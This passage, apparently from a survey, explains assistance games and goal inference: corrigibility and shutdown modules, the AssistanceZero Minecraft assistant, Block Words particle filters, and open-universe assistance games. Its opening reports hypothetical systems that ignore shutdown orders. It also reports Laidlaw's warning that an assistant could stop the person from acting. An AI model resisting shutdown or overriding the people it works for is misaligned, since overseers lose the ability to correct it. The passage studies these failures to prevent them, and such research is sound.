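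Carey replies that the test relies on parts of the model that may be wrong. Suppose the assistant's software records both rice flour and wheat flour as "flour". The shopper orders rice flour ten times, and the assistant correctly predicts "flour" every time. It passes the test, starts choosing for itself, and buys wheat flour. In Carey's version, the system could confuse shutting down with another action, and could then ignore shutdown orders permanently while its predictions still looked perfect. The test can detect missing features, but not an error that affects the prediction and the record of the person's action in the same way.

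### Putting shutdown under a separate rule

Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that programmers can verify on its own. It should work even if the system has the wrong prior, the wrong reward formula or the wrong categories of action. Carey leaves open how to keep such a system from having an incentive to interfere with the module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system separate scores for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Deference has enough weight that the task cannot outweigh it. In a version of Carey's game with only two of these scores, a faulty system expects 54 from carrying on without approval and at least 0 from waiting. If it also gets 30 for waiting and −30 for not waiting, the totals are 24 for carrying on and at least 30 for waiting,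 so it waits even though its estimate of the task is badly wrong. The designer has to know a limit on the task score to set the weights, but doesn't need a list that contains the person's goal.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the reward so that the system loses no reward by accepting a shutdown. For each action, the system receives the value it would expect if it refused to shut down, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Carey's faulty system would get 54 for carrying on and refusing, and slightly more for the same action if it accepted. Hudson points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to maximize the person's utility, whereas this change applies to nearly any goal. The change produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and, when written into prompts, in language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also doubts that uncertainty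 will work in practice. It conjectures that AI systems usually treat their goal as settled, but acknowledges that others disagree.

A separate rule still has to work correctly. Nayebi proves that the assistant always waits in a one-step game with exact scores. If the system has to learn the scores, the proof gives only an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit rises in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can leave the person worse off on average, and rules this out only by assuming that the person stops the assistant whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. A shopper who approves every cart without looking doesn't meet that assumption, and can end up with wheat flour even if the assistant is perfectly obedient.

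## A Minecraft building assistant with more than 10^400 possible goals

If an assistant fails because the person's goal is missing from its list, an obvious remedy is to list every possible goal. Laidlaw and colleagues came close to testing this with AssistanceZero, a method for training an assistant that helps people in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. The person builds a house, and the assistant, which can't see the plan, helps by placing and breaking blocks. Every possible arrangement of blocks is a possible goal.

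### How a small grid produces so many goals

Each extra cell multiplies the number of possible arrangements. The grid in the experiments measures 11 × 10 × 10, or 1,100 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten block types, including air. One cell therefore has 10 possible contents, two cells have 10 × 10 = 100 arrangements, and 400 cells have 10^400. A house must leave a gap of one block on every side, so the largest possible house fills a space of 9 × 8 × 8, or 576 cells. That space allows 10^576 arrangements, so "over 10^400" is a conservative estimate.

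Ruling out goals by watching the person would be almost useless on its own. In the 400-cell example, 10^399 layouts remain possible after the person places one stone block. If every layout were equally probable, the assistant could watch the person finish 399 cells and still have only a one in ten chance of guessing the last.

The assistant can help only because houses have structure. For example, a stone wall usually continues in stone. Laidlaw and colleagues took the goals from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built when researchers asked them to build any house they liked. Laidlaw's team used separate houses for training and testing.

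The shared reward measures progress towards the hidden house:

reward = changes still needed before the actions − changes still needed after them

A change means placing or breaking one block. A correct change earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever makes it.

### Predicting cells instead of houses

To apply Bayes' rule directly, the assistant would need a probability for every layout. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network that takes everything both players have done so far as input and predicts, for each cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house. The network outputs 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, and the program never lists a complete goal.

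These predictions are enough for planning because the reward adds up cell by cell. To decide whether to put stone in an empty cell, the assistant needs only the prediction for that cell. If the assistant gives stone a probability of 0.7 and air 0.3, placing the stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the expected reward is −0.2 and the assistant should leave the cell empty.

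The shortcut loses information about which blocks go together. Suppose the walls are either all stone or all brick, with equal probability. The network then gives each wall cell a 0.5 probability of stone and 0.5 of brick, just as it would if the walls were a random mixture of the two. The network can make up for this loss by predicting again after every action. Once the person places one stone block, the probability of stone can rise along the whole wall.

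The network learned to make these predictions by practising with a simulated person for about 8 million time steps. The training program compared each prediction with the house the simulated person was actually building. The network tended to fit its predictions too closely to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalized it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. When they removed its memory of previous steps, the assistant no longer contributed anything to the house.

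### Planning around a hidden house

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero chooses a move by tree search, simulating many possible continuations and focusing on the promising ones. This requires a way to determine what each move leads to and how good the result is. The Minecraft assistant can't determine either, because the next state depends partly on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden house.

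The network fills both gaps. Besides the contents of each cell, it predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the total future reward. Each simulated continuation begins with the assistant action that has the highest score:

score = average value so far + c × network's preference × √(tries of all actions) ÷ (1 + tries of this action)

The constant c, which was 1 for the assistant, sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried placing a wall block eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and digging once, with a value of 0.5. The network's preference is 0.2 for placing the block and 0.3 for digging. Placing the block scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 ÷ 9 = 0.67, and digging scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.95. The search tries digging next because it has explored it so little.

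The program then draws an action for the person from the network's prediction, works out the resulting grid and estimates the reward from the cell probabilities. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where the network estimates the remaining reward. The program uses that estimate to update the average value of every action along the way. In training, the assistant ran 100 such simulations before each action, and the network learned to suggest the actions the search favoured.

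### Results with simulated builders

The assistant needs a realistic simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a person. Two had learned to build as efficiently as possible, and one of those approximated the Boltzmann model. Both finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that imitated 18 recorded games by five people predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly. The most realistic model combined imitation with tree search. The assistants trained with the two efficient builders performed worst.

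The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with other ways of training an assistant, using houses that none of the assistants had seen:

| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's block changes | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
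| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation plus search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation plus search | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation plus search | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation plus search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learns by trial and error without separately predicting the goal. Early in training, most of the blocks the PPO assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version received rewards only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by doing the work itself and stopping the person from acting. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra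 computation during the test.

The other two assistants learned by imitation. The pretrained one learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The researchers then made the second by fine-tuning the pretrained one on recordings of an experienced player acting as the assistant. They had only nine recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with many more. They also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training a chatbot, because they found it hard to apply to this game.

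### Results with sixteen people

Sixteen people took part in the study with real players. Each built one house five times, first as practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants because people get faster at building a house they have built before. They did not tell participants which assistant they were playing with.

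Participants rated the human expert's helpfulness at an average of 4.0 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7. The 90% confidence intervals extended at most half a point either way. Participants also made significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when working alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one recording that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. In another, it watches the person outline a foundation and starts digging inside the outline.

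However, the researchers assigned each of these people a house from the same collection and displayed it in the game as a transparent blueprint. The person therefore didn't have to decide what to build and had a complete layout to follow from the first block. The assistant had trained on houses of the same kind. A ship is also one of the 10^400 possible goals, but the study doesn't show whether the assistant could help someone build one.

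### What no layout can express

Someone who asks for a welcoming house might be equally happy with a window to the left or right of the door. Because each goal is one finished layout, these count as two different goals in the game. If each has a probability of 0.5, removing the wall block on the left earns +1 under one goal and −1 under the other. The expected reward is 0, so the assistant has no reason to make either window, even though either one would please the person.

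A layout can't specify a deadline such as "finish before dinner". The training favours earlier rewards over later ones, but it does so equally for every goal. A layout also can't specify that the person wants to build the door without help, because a correct block earns +1 whoever places it.

Adding block types or cells would not help with any of these requests. In the 400-cell example, an eleventh block type would raise the number of goals from 10^400 to about 10^417, and doubling the number of cells would raise it to 10^800, but all the new goals would still be layouts. If the designer instead paired each layout with one of 100 deadlines, there would be only 10^402 goals, but the person could ask for the house by dinner time. The designer would have to think of deadlines beforehand, whereas in an open-ended goal space the assistant could add the deadline when the person first mentioned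 it.

The size of the set also makes a missing goal hard to notice, as Bobu and colleagues warned when they tested their robot arm. In Minecraft, nearly any action fits some layout. If the person knocks a hole in a wall to let in more light, the assistant can infer that this cell should be empty and perhaps guess that similar cells should be too. But none of its candidate goals means "more light", and the person's action doesn't show that one is missing.

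### What the fixed grid makes possible

Because of these limits, a program can calculate the reward exactly by counting blocks, whereas nobody has a formula for whether a house looks welcoming. The assistant could therefore practise for millions of steps without anyone judging the results.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by collecting a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The designers would still choose the training tasks in advance, and the reward would be only as reliable as the judge. They also suggest representing a programming goal as a set of tests that the code must pass. If the person could not see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the person had missed.

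The company Gensyn has since tried assistance games on programming. Its *Introducing CodeAssist* describes an assistant that uses the lines a programmer keeps or deletes to learn when to step in. The first version handles only short exercises with predefined tests, so the tasks are again fixed in advance.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), avoids inferring the goal. Its coding assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This help is like digging a foundation, which most houses need, and leaving the person to make the choices that distinguish one goal from another.

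There is no proof that AssistanceZero plays the game well. For a repeated version of the game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide algorithms which guarantee that, in the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. But the time these algorithms may need grows with the number of possible preferences, and a program that spent even one step on each of 10^400 goals would never finish. AssistanceZero avoids this problem because its network can predict each cell of a layout separately, but a goal such as "welcoming" does not split into cells.

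Other recent building assistants rely on language models. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a language model inferred what a human partner was trying to build and planned the next step, while conventional software checked that the step was physically possible. In tests with human participants, the system needed fewer steps than one trained in advance on many pairs of goals, and participants trusted it more.

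A building task in *MindZero* (2026) has few possible goals, because the person only wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper still has to propose its own guesses instead of choosing from a list. It may work on the wrong blocks if it settles on a guess too early, but waiting too long leaves it little time to help.

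## How people guess a word without a word list

When a friend walks to the kitchen, people can guess why without a list of reasons to choose from. They might think of a snack or a cup of tea, and if the friend fills the kettle, tea becomes the better guess. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a program that also comes up with guesses and then checks them against what the person does. They tested whether its guesses resemble people's.

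The test is a game called Block Words. An animated builder moves lettered blocks one at a time, and observers guess which word the finished tower will spell. Earlier versions gave observers 5 to 20 words to choose from. In this version, the researchers told them only that the word was English and had three to eight letters. The blocks on screen could spell between 145 and 807 such words, depending on the scenario.

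A tower reads from top to bottom, so the builder starts with the last letter. Suppose the n is already on the k and the builder adds the i. An observer may think of "pink". The builder then puts the t on the p. "Pink" still fits the letters i-n-k, but a builder spelling it needs the p next and would have to take the t off first. An observer who expects the builder to be reasonably efficient will drop that guess.

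### Proposing words and checking them

The program is a particle filter, a method that keeps a small set of guesses, called particles, and gives each one a weight. As evidence arrives, it changes the weights, drops weak guesses and brings in new ones. If the program keeps N words, it does the following after every move:

1. It proposes N new words that fit what the builder has stacked.
2. It gives each new word a weight based on how common the word is and how well it explains all the moves so far, with a correction for how readily the program proposed it.
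3. It multiplies the weight of each older word by the probability of the latest move.
4. It draws N words at random from the old and new ones together, favouring those with high weights.
5. It merges identical words and adds up their weights.

The proposals in step 1 come from an n-gram model, a simple statistical model of which letters tend to occur together in English words. Given i-n-k, it can produce "pink" or "think" almost instantly without searching a dictionary. The program usually completes the tower the builder has just added to, provided it looks like part of a word. For example, if the letters are nine times as probable under the n-gram model as in a random tower of the same height, the program completes that tower with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the builder may have moved a block only to reach one underneath, so the program tries to form a word with one of the blocks that were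 underneath. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look most like words.

With proposals alone, the program would keep suggesting "pink", so it also applies inverse planning to every word. It estimates how many steps the builder would need to finish the word after each possible move, and converts these estimates into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. The researchers set β to 1, so a move that makes the route three steps longer than the best move would is about 20 times less probable (e³ ≈ 20). The program limits its planning for each word and assumes that the builder's planning is limited in the same way.

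Suppose the program has two candidate words, "pink" and "sink", each with a weight of 0.5, and the builder moves the t from the s onto the p. A builder spelling "sink" has to move the t off the s, so say that this move has a probability of 0.4 for "sink" and 0.02 for "pink". By Bayes' rule, the weights become 0.2 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.95, for "sink" and about 0.05 for "pink". If the program then draws two words from this pair, it draws "sink" both times about nine times in ten. In that case, it merges the two copies and no longer has "pink" as a candidate.

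The correction in step 2 keeps a word from gaining weight just because the program proposes it often, rather than because the evidence supports it. Suppose two words are equally common and explain the moves equally well, but the n-gram model proposes one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Without the correction, the first word would get 90% of the total weight on average. The program corrects for this by dividing each word's weight by the probability of proposing it. The first word gets 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, each time it is proposed, and the second gets 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Each then contributes the same amount on average, because 0.9 × (1 ÷ 0.9) and 0.1 × (1 ÷ 0.1) both equal 1.

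### Comparing the program with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the US and showed each of them 8 of 16 animated scenarios. The animation paused at several points so people could type as many guesses as they liked and remove any they no longer considered likely. A correct guess earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by the number of guesses, so someone with four guesses could earn at most 2.5 cents. The researchers treated each person as believing that all of their guesses were equally likely.

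The scenarios fell into four conditions:

| Condition | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | Stacks the word more or less directly, so completing a partial word is enough |
| Irrational alternatives | Makes moves that would be senseless for some of the obvious guesses, as with "pink" |
| Garden paths | Starts with moves that suggest one word but only prepare for another |
| Uncommon words | Spells a longer or rarer word, such as "chump" or "wizard" |

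The researchers compared the full program with exact inference, which applies Bayes' rule to every English word the blocks can spell, and with the proposals alone, without inverse planning. To measure how closely each matched people's guesses, they divided the probability that the two sets of guesses share by the total they cover. Suppose people split their guesses evenly between "sink" and "think", while a program gives "sink" and "pink" a probability of 0.5 each. The two sets share 0.5, on "sink", and together cover 1.5, so the score is 0.33.

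The full program scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of particles, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. People scored 0.44 against each other when the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared them. The full program closed about a third of the gap between exact inference and the agreement among people.

The averages are close, but the methods differ more in the condition with irrational alternatives. In one of its scenarios, the builder puts the m on the f. Someone spelling "fake" would not cover the f, and someone spelling "make" would put the m on the tower they were building, so "take" becomes the better guess. People, exact inference and the full program all made this inference, but the proposals alone did not. Across the condition, people were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone, which is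 good evidence that they consider whether a guess explains the builder's moves.

Two choices in the analysis might have affected the comparison. First, the researchers chose the program's settings to match the same people they then compared it with. However, they set β, the planning limit and the starting probabilities by fitting exact inference first, so any bias from those settings probably favoured exact inference. Second, they excluded 139 of the 800 scenario responses because the person had added guesses without ever removing one, which they took as a failure to follow instructions, and another 36 because the guesses never changed. Excluding responses with no removed guesses could make the remaining ones look more like those of a program that removes guesses.

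### Why two guesses matched people best

The program matched people best with only two particles. With so few, its answers vary from run to run, and this variation was also the closest to the variation between people. Exact inference always gives the same answer to the same scenario, so it can't explain why people disagree.

Keeping few guesses cost surprisingly little accuracy, measured as the average probability given to the true word. In the main tests, the full program scored 0.153 with two particles and 0.183 with ten, its best result. The researchers also timed each method on a laptop in separate runs:

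| Method | Particles | Seconds per move | Average probability of true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | – | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Full program | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Full program | 10 | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| Full program | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals alone | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| Proposals alone | 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

With two particles, the full program was about 90 times as fast as exact inference, and extra particles mainly made its answers more consistent. The program was able to do better than exact inference, despite being an approximation, because exact inference is the best method on average only for words and moves that follow its own assumptions, and the researchers designed these 16 scenarios by hand. With a more thorough planner, exact inference rose to 0.186 but took 38 seconds per move, while the full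 program reached 0.204 with 20 particles in about two seconds.

Inverse planning also compensated for poor proposals. In one version, the program completed a random tower instead of using the latest move. With five particles, these proposals alone gave the true word a probability of 0.071. Filtering them with inverse planning raised it to 0.162, close to the 0.163 that the better proposals reached with the same filter and number of particles.

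Keeping few guesses can lead to mistakes in the garden-path scenarios, where early moves suggest the wrong word. In one, the early moves suggest "atom" or "custom", but the builder is only preparing to spell something else. People and the two-particle program held on to these words too long, whereas exact inference was much more uncertain from the start. If both of the program's particles are wrong words, the true word has no weight until the program proposes it. With more particles, the program largely avoided the mistake.

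People held on to misleading guesses even longer than the program did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people look for new guesses only at certain moments, rather than after every move as the program does. It would make sense to look when no current guess explains the latest move, much as the robot arm asked for a new feature when β was low.

### A word that never comes to mind

In another scenario, the builder spelled "chump" with moves that made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last move, and the two-particle program did no better. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves earlier, even though it also treated the word as rare.

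A low starting probability is much less of an obstacle than a low chance of being proposed. If a word starts with a probability of 0.001, a few moves that fit only that word can make it the most probable, but only once the program has proposed it. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of being the right word. With two proposals after each of 12 moves, the program has about a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of never proposing it. With 50 proposals per move, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Dividing a word's weight by its chance of being proposed does not help here, because this only affects words that the program has proposed.

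Block Words is open-ended, but the set of possible words is finite, and a computer could go through all of them in a few seconds per move. This let the researchers check the program against exact inference, which would be impossible for a goal such as planning a good party. The builder kept the same goal throughout, and the observers could not ask about it.

The study measured how closely the program resembled people and how much probability it gave to the true word, but nobody used the program to help the builder. An assistant that resembled people perfectly would also miss "chump". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the program as a possible tool for assistants because it is fast. An assistant should probably use more particles than people seem to.

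### Letting a language model make the proposals

A language model can suggest why someone is walking to the kitchen, which an n-gram model of English spelling can't do. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) used language models to propose goals and set their starting probabilities. They found both the proposed goals and the probabilities more informative than a simpler baseline. Much of the later work comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

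Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model write 20 hypotheses about what a person likes and estimate how probable various actions would be under each. A program then applied Bayes' rule to these estimates. In one test, a simulated office worker called Alice chose four meals. She ate Thai food once, but illness, location or availability led her to eat something else the other three times. The method gave a combined probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that matched her real preferences, for Thai and Indian food. When the same language model rated the hypotheses directly, it gave those two 5% and mostly favored hypotheses that she liked plain or comfort food.

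This was a single scenario, and both preferences happened to be among the 20 hypotheses. The language model wrote the list before the first meal and never revised it, so a missing preference could not have been added later. Gelpí and colleagues suggest using a particle filter to revise the list, and warn that a language model may generate stereotyped hypotheses.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built something close to such a filter, called thought-tracing. It keeps four sentences about what a character in a story may be thinking. After each event, a language model rewrites every sentence and rates how likely the character's action would be if that sentence were true, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a few sentences hold most of the weight, the method resamples them, and when the sentences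 become too similar, it paraphrases them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter with language-model proposals to guide a robot arm.

Thought-tracing lacks two features of the Block Words program. It only develops its existing guesses, without also proposing new ones at every step, and paraphrasing a wrong guess does not correct it. It also doesn't correct for how likely the language model is to propose each guess, because most commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed. The language model receives the character's action before it writes its guesses, so the action influences both the proposals and the weights and can count twice.

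The method helped more with beliefs than with goals. On a set of stories in which characters often have false beliefs, it raised the accuracy of the language model GPT-4o from 59.5% to 76%. In another test, models had to infer what a person searching an apartment was looking for, with letters in place of the names of rooms and objects. On these goal questions, accuracy fell for all four language models that Kim and colleagues combined with the method, with drops ranging from 2 percentage points for GPT-4o to 15 for Llama 3.3. Three of the four exceeded their original accuracy when they also reasoned step by step before answering.

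A language model's ratings may be a weak substitute for inverse planning. In a similar task with lettered blocks, Gusmão and colleagues recorded one case in which a language model's explanation was that the latest move fitted certain goals on its list but was not enough evidence to prefer any of them. The Block Words program would have raised the weights of goals that made the move more probable.

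*AutoToM* (2025) also has a language model propose hypotheses and estimate probabilities, but it adjusts how much of the story it considers. It starts with the latest event and adds earlier events, or factors such as the person's beliefs, if the result is still too uncertain. With GPT-4o as its language model, it answered 81% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Dropping unlikely hypotheses early saved a lot of computation with little effect on accuracy. However, the method stops once its probabilities are concentrated enough, even if the right hypothesis is missing. It also sometimes proposes hypotheses that are irrelevant to the question.

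Another approach is to train the language model to make better guesses. *MindZero* rewards a model for guesses that make the person's observed actions likely, so nobody has to label what the person was thinking. This uses the check that Block Words applies to each guess as a training signal for the model that produces the guesses. But several guesses can explain the same actions equally well, and this reward alone would not favor the true one.

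An observer may also have to come up with the actions a person could have taken but didn't. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied situations such as two people biting into the same burrito. This suggests a close relationship if they could easily have fetched a knife, but much less so if the nearest knife was far away. A language model proposed the alternatives and rated their effort, how well they satisfied the pair's wishes and how much personal contact they involved. Inverse planning then used these ratings to make the inferences. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the method's average judgments in each condition correlated with people's at about 0.99. However, the researchers had decided in advance what to infer. People rated how much the pair wanted something, how close they were and how much effort the alternative would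 take, and did not have to think of a goal themselves.

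## Assistance games whose set of goals can grow

The Block Words program can add a guess at any point, but it assumes the builder is spelling one word throughout. The shopper planning a cake wants several things at once, and may add or drop some before checkout. Ma and colleagues call their model of this situation an open-universe assistance game (OU-AG), which was also the title of the first version of their paper. It combines the assistance game, in which only the person knows the goal, with older work on reasoning about an unknown number of objects.

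### Worlds with an unknown number of things

*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) explains the term "open universe" with an example. If William's father is Bill and Junior's father is Bill, how many children does Bill have? A database would return two, because it treats different names as different things and anything unnamed as nonexistent. Without those assumptions, William and Junior could be the same child, and Bill could have other children nobody has mentioned, so the answer is any number from one upwards. Using a fixed list of goals means making the same assumptions, that every entry is a different goal and that there are no other goals.

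An open-universe probability model drops both assumptions and still gives every possible world a probability. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing such models. The language relies on number statements, which give the probability of each possible number of objects of some kind. One of Russell's examples, about earthquakes and burglar alarms, has one to three geological regions with zero to four houses in each. Even this small model allows 317,680,374 different worlds.

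A number statement doesn't need an upper limit. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 assigns a probability of about 0.22 to exactly three objects, 0.0008 to ten, and some probability to every larger number. With enough evidence, the system can therefore infer that there are a hundred objects, although nobody listed them.

Radar tracking is a typical use of open-universe models. Each turn of the dish produces unlabelled blips. A new aircraft may have appeared, an old one may have left, and some blips are false alarms. The system has to work out how many aircraft there are and which blips came from each one. References in academic papers pose a similar problem. People cite the same book in many ways, so in 2002 the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Norvig. An open-universe model made two to three times fewer errors than CiteSeer on four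 standard tests.

These models leave the number of objects open, but the designer still chooses the kinds. For example, a radar model can detect any number of aircraft, but it can't detect a ship unless the designer has included ships as a kind of object.

*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea from inference to action. A POMDP is a model of an agent that can't fully see its world, and the paper's version covers cases such as noticing a new object and picking it up. Part of the difficulty was describing what the agent can do, because an instruction to pick up an object makes sense only if the agent can tell which object the instruction refers to.

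Ma and colleagues illustrate this step with the shop's stock. In an ordinary POMDP, the designer has to list every product the shop might carry. In the open-universe version, the state consists of the cart and a set of items, each with a description and a mark showing whether it is in stock. The assistant has beliefs about how many items there are, what they are and which are in stock.

### Putting goals in place of objects

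An OU-AG treats goals much as the radar model treats aircraft. They can appear and disappear, and the person's remarks are evidence about them. To concentrate on the goals, Ma and colleagues assume that the assistant can see everything else. They write the game as

⟨{S, Θ}, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, r, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | Grocery example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the environment | Every possible cart |
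| Θ | Possible goals | Every request a shopper could make |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Replies in ordinary language |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Searching the stock, changing the cart, asking a question, checking out |
| T | Probabilities of the next state | How the cart and the shopper's goals change |
| r | The reward both players receive | The number of current goals the cart satisfies |
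| γ | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | How much a later reward counts |

Ma and colleagues use the same symbols for the original assistance game, and the difference is in the state. The original state is (sₜ, θ), where sₜ is the cart at time t and θ has no time label because the goal never changes. In an OU-AG, the state is

(sₜ, {θₜⁱ})

The braces indicate a set, and i numbers the goals in it. The set may contain one goal now and four later.

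The transition T gives the probability of moving from (sₜ, {θₜⁱ}) to (sₜ₊₁, {θₜ₊₁ⁱ}) after the action aₜ. A single step can change the cart, the goals or both. Because T depends on the assistant's actions, a question might change what the shopper wants as well as reveal it.

In principle, this removes the problem that a goal with zero probability stays at zero. The assistant first uses T to predict how the goals may have changed, and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts certain that the shopper has no objection to dairy, but T gives the shopper a 10% chance of acquiring the goal "no dairy" in each round. The assistant's belief in that goal rises to 0.1 before the shopper does anything. The shopper then picks oat milk, which has a probability of 0.88 with the goal and 0.12 without it, as in the earlier example. The belief becomes 0.088 ÷ (0.088 + 0.108), or about 0.45.

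The 10% was an assumption, and the framework doesn't supply a better figure. Ma and colleagues define T to include a distribution over the next set of goals but give no formula for that distribution. A radar designer can use physics and past traffic to estimate how often aircraft appear, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a shopper is to think of a nut allergy, or of a guest who hates coconut.

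The reward adds up the goals the current state satisfies:

r(s, {g₁, …, gₙ}) = r(s, g₁) + … + r(s, gₙ)

Each term is 1 or 0, as in the game with a single goal.

This sum makes it easy to compare carts when the goals are uncertain. Twenty possible goals can form 2²⁰ sets, about a million, and a complete belief assigns a probability to each set. But the assistant can calculate a cart's expected reward from just the 20 probabilities that the individual goals are active. If "vanilla" has a probability of 0.9 and "no dairy" 0.7, a cart that satisfies both has an expected reward of 1.6. AssistanceZero used a similar shortcut when it predicted each Minecraft cell separately. Both shortcuts lose information about which possibilities go together. For example, the 20 probabilities don't capture that a shopper who drops vanilla will probably want chocolate.

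### How the set changes during the conversation

The cake conversation shows the set growing and shrinking. The first three rows follow Ma and colleagues' example, and the last two add a specific brand:

| Event | Shopper's goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| The shopper makes a request | "buy cake ingredients" |
| The shopper gives details | "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" |
| The assistant asks about other considerations | "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12"; "don't buy dairy" |
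| The shopper names a brand of vanilla extract | "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12"; "don't buy dairy"; "buy this brand of extract" |
| The assistant puts the extract in the cart | "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12"; "don't buy dairy" |

The goal of buying the extract disappears in the last row because, in Ma and colleagues' example, items stop being goals once they are in the cart. This works for a shopping list, but it would fail for "don't buy dairy". An empty cart already satisfies that goal, so an assistant that deleted every satisfied goal would delete it immediately and could then add butter. A goal of keeping something true has to stay in the set until checkout. An OU-AG allows this, but the designer has to define T so that it treats the two kinds of goal differently.

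The reward also depends on when a satisfied goal leaves the set. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the game continues indefinitely. A goal that stays in the set after the assistant satisfies it contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it leaves one step later, it contributes 1. If it leaves in the same step, it contributes 0 because the reward counts only active goals, so the assistant has no reason to satisfy it. A designer could avoid this by giving the reward only at checkout and keeping satisfied goals on record until then. Ma and colleagues' simpler POMDP of the shop already gives no reward before the purchase.

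### Why write goals as sentences

Mathematically, the goals in an OU-AG don't have to be sentences. The set Θ could contain reward weights, logical formulas or programs, but then, as in the radar model, there could be any number of goals, but only of kinds the designer had provided for. With sentences, the shopper can introduce a new kind of goal.

| Form | "No dairy" in this form | What the designer must provide |
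|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | A large negative weight on the number of dairy items | A feature that counts dairy items |
| Logical formula | For every item x in the cart, x is not dairy | A definition of "dairy" |
| Program | Go through the cart and return 0 if any item is dairy, otherwise 1 | Code that recognises dairy items |
| Sentence | "Don't buy dairy" | Something that understands the sentence |

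People already state their goals in sentences, which let them combine conditions freely. A shopper can say "no dairy, unless the only dairy-free chocolate costs more than $5", and nobody has to prepare a feature for that exception. One simulated shopper in Ma and colleagues' tests wants a cozy, nostalgic dinner that could have come from a mid-century kitchen, a goal that would be hard to write as a formula.

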